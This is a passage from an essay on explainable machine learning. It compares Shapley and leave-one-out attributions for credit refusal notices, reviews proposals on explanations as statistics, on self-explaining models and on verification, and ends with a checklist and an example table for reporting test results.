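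The legal setting is less helpful for dealing with interactions. Shapley values suit the notice if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the difference in scores, but the law doesn't require the notice to state shares. The notice is also meant to educate applicants, which favours naming the entries whose correction would help most. Leave-one-out does this for this applicant, but not for one who would get the penalty for either problem alone.

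Shanklin and colleagues leave this conflict unresolved and don't examine how the procedure assesses and combines its comparisons. Their case supports choosing a specification by use, because the law and its purposes rule out some choices and give reasons for others. But even a long-established legal duty with published guidance doesn't determine one measure, so a lender still has some freedom to choose the notice it prefers. Publishing the chosen specification and the reasons for it would at least let regulators challenge that choice.

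### Explanations as statistics

The disagreement looks less strange if attributions are seen as summaries. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explainer condenses a complicated function the way a mean or median condenses a dataset. In their terms, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation has one because it answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?"

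Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. The first is convergence, as when several mathematicians defined computable functions in very different ways and their definitions turned out to be equivalent. The second is derivation, in which researchers start from properties the concept must have and prove that only one formula has them all.

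Feature attributions show little convergence, because different formalizations of "important to the prediction" give different answers. Shapley's theorem is a derivation, but only people who accept its axioms have reason to accept its result. Bordt and colleagues conclude that many explainers lack an interpretation. That is fair if the explainers are meant to measure "importance", but too harsh on leave-one-out, which clearly measures something narrower, the effect of changing one entry.

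They also doubt that benchmarks can supply a missing interpretation. No one would collect typical datasets to find out whether the mean or the median is the better summary, because both can be correct. People use the median income to describe a typical household and the mean to work out a total. Similarly, tests can show whether software calculates a Shapley value accurately, but not whether an applicant wanted one.

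Fairness measures are statistics of a model too. Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors checking whether a model satisfies a particular fairness condition measure that condition directly instead of trying to infer it from a general-purpose explanation.

### Models that make explanations easier to check

Madsen and colleagues would change the models. Their 2024 paper describes three approaches, all of which need their own evidence of faithfulness.

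One approach is to train a model on inputs with parts missing, as in the masking experiments. This makes one kind of claim much easier to check, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right claim to check.

Another approach trains a model to work with a particular explainer. Often the explainer selects part of the input and the model predicts from that part alone. However, the explainer may start making the prediction itself. For example, it could select a comma from every negative film review and a full stop from every positive one. The model would then learn to predict perfectly from the punctuation, although the explainer had already classified the review. Training the two separately can prevent this, but the explainer may still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

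The third approach is to ask a language model to explain itself. The same weights produce both the prediction and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on everything that led to its answer. But it learns what a convincing explanation looks like from examples written by people who couldn't see how the model works. Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that such explanations were faithful and no known way to make them so. They want every new approach to start with a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness.

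### Doing without explanations

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), written by a large group that includes Haufe, proposes largely abandoning after-the-fact explanations as a way to earn users' trust. Instead, qualified experts would verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results. The paper's model is medicine, where doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

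Some researchers argue that after-the-fact explanation is paradoxical. If a simpler model represented a black box perfectly, they reason, the original would no longer be a black box, so any useful simplification must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But a short statement about a model can be incomplete and still true, which is also the weakness in the claim that every explanation must be wrong because it loses information.

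They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI system with explanations. The explanations didn't help them recognize the bias. The drop alone doesn't show that the explanations did harm, because the biased predictions could have lowered accuracy without them. But the study is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a safeguard.

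Verification may be the better choice when people mainly need reliable predictions. It can't replace a credit notice, because proof that a lender predicts defaults accurately doesn't show why it refused an applicant's loan. Afroogh and colleagues also see a role for faithful technical analysis of models, which would still need tests.

Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep explanations but judge them largely by whether they help people do a particular task, such as finding bugs or auditing a model. They suggest checking whether automatic measures, including those of faithfulness, predict success at that task before relying on them. This would reveal measures that are precise but useless, as well as explanations that are faithful but unhelpful, such as telling a loan applicant that they would be approved if they were younger.

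Better performance doesn't make an explanation true, however. Haufe and colleagues warn that people may adapt their judgement to incorrect explanations they have seen, so that the two reinforce each other. Moshkovitz and colleagues agree that faithfulness is usually necessary, but make an exception when someone only wants to know whether to rely on an output.

### What a report of test results should state

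Two checklists from 2026 cover much of what readers need. In one, Moshkovitz and colleagues ask whether a paper defines its goal precisely, makes claims that an experiment could refute, uses faithfulness tests that match the goal, describes a real application, and evaluates the method with people in that setting.

Sarpong and Commey's ten items are more technical. They cover the model and the exact output under study, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the meaning of absence, the path or sampling method, the axioms satisfied, and the approximation error. They also include the result of a randomization test, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and any known failures that could apply.

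Their own example, a credit-risk model with SHAP values, shows why a completed checklist may not be enough. They report an infidelity of 0.012 under slight random noise. But SHAP values aren't meant to predict the effect of slight noise, so this isn't a necessary test for them. A reader also can't tell whether 0.012 is good. The model is a collection of decision trees, whose output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. Slight noise may rarely change the output, so attributing zero to every feature might score just as well.

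A useful report would therefore also state the claim in words, explain why the claim requires each test, and give a pass mark chosen in advance. For a lender that uses leave-one-out scores, the report might look like this.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Correcting this entry alone lowers the score by this many points |
| Use | Telling applicants which single correction would help most |
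| Model and output | The version in use since March; the score before the decision |
| Baseline | "No" for each of the four problems |
| Test, and why the claim requires it | Reset each entry alone and rerun the same model, because the claim predicts that result |
| Pass mark | An error below 0.1 points for every entry |
| Cases | All applicants refused in April, not a selection |
| Other tests run | Sum of scores against the total change: failed for applicants with both a short credit history and high utilization |
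| Claims the results don't support | The effect of correcting two entries together |

The failed test belongs in the report even though it doesn't refute the lender's claim. It shows that the scores don't divide up the total, so an applicant shouldn't add two of them together.
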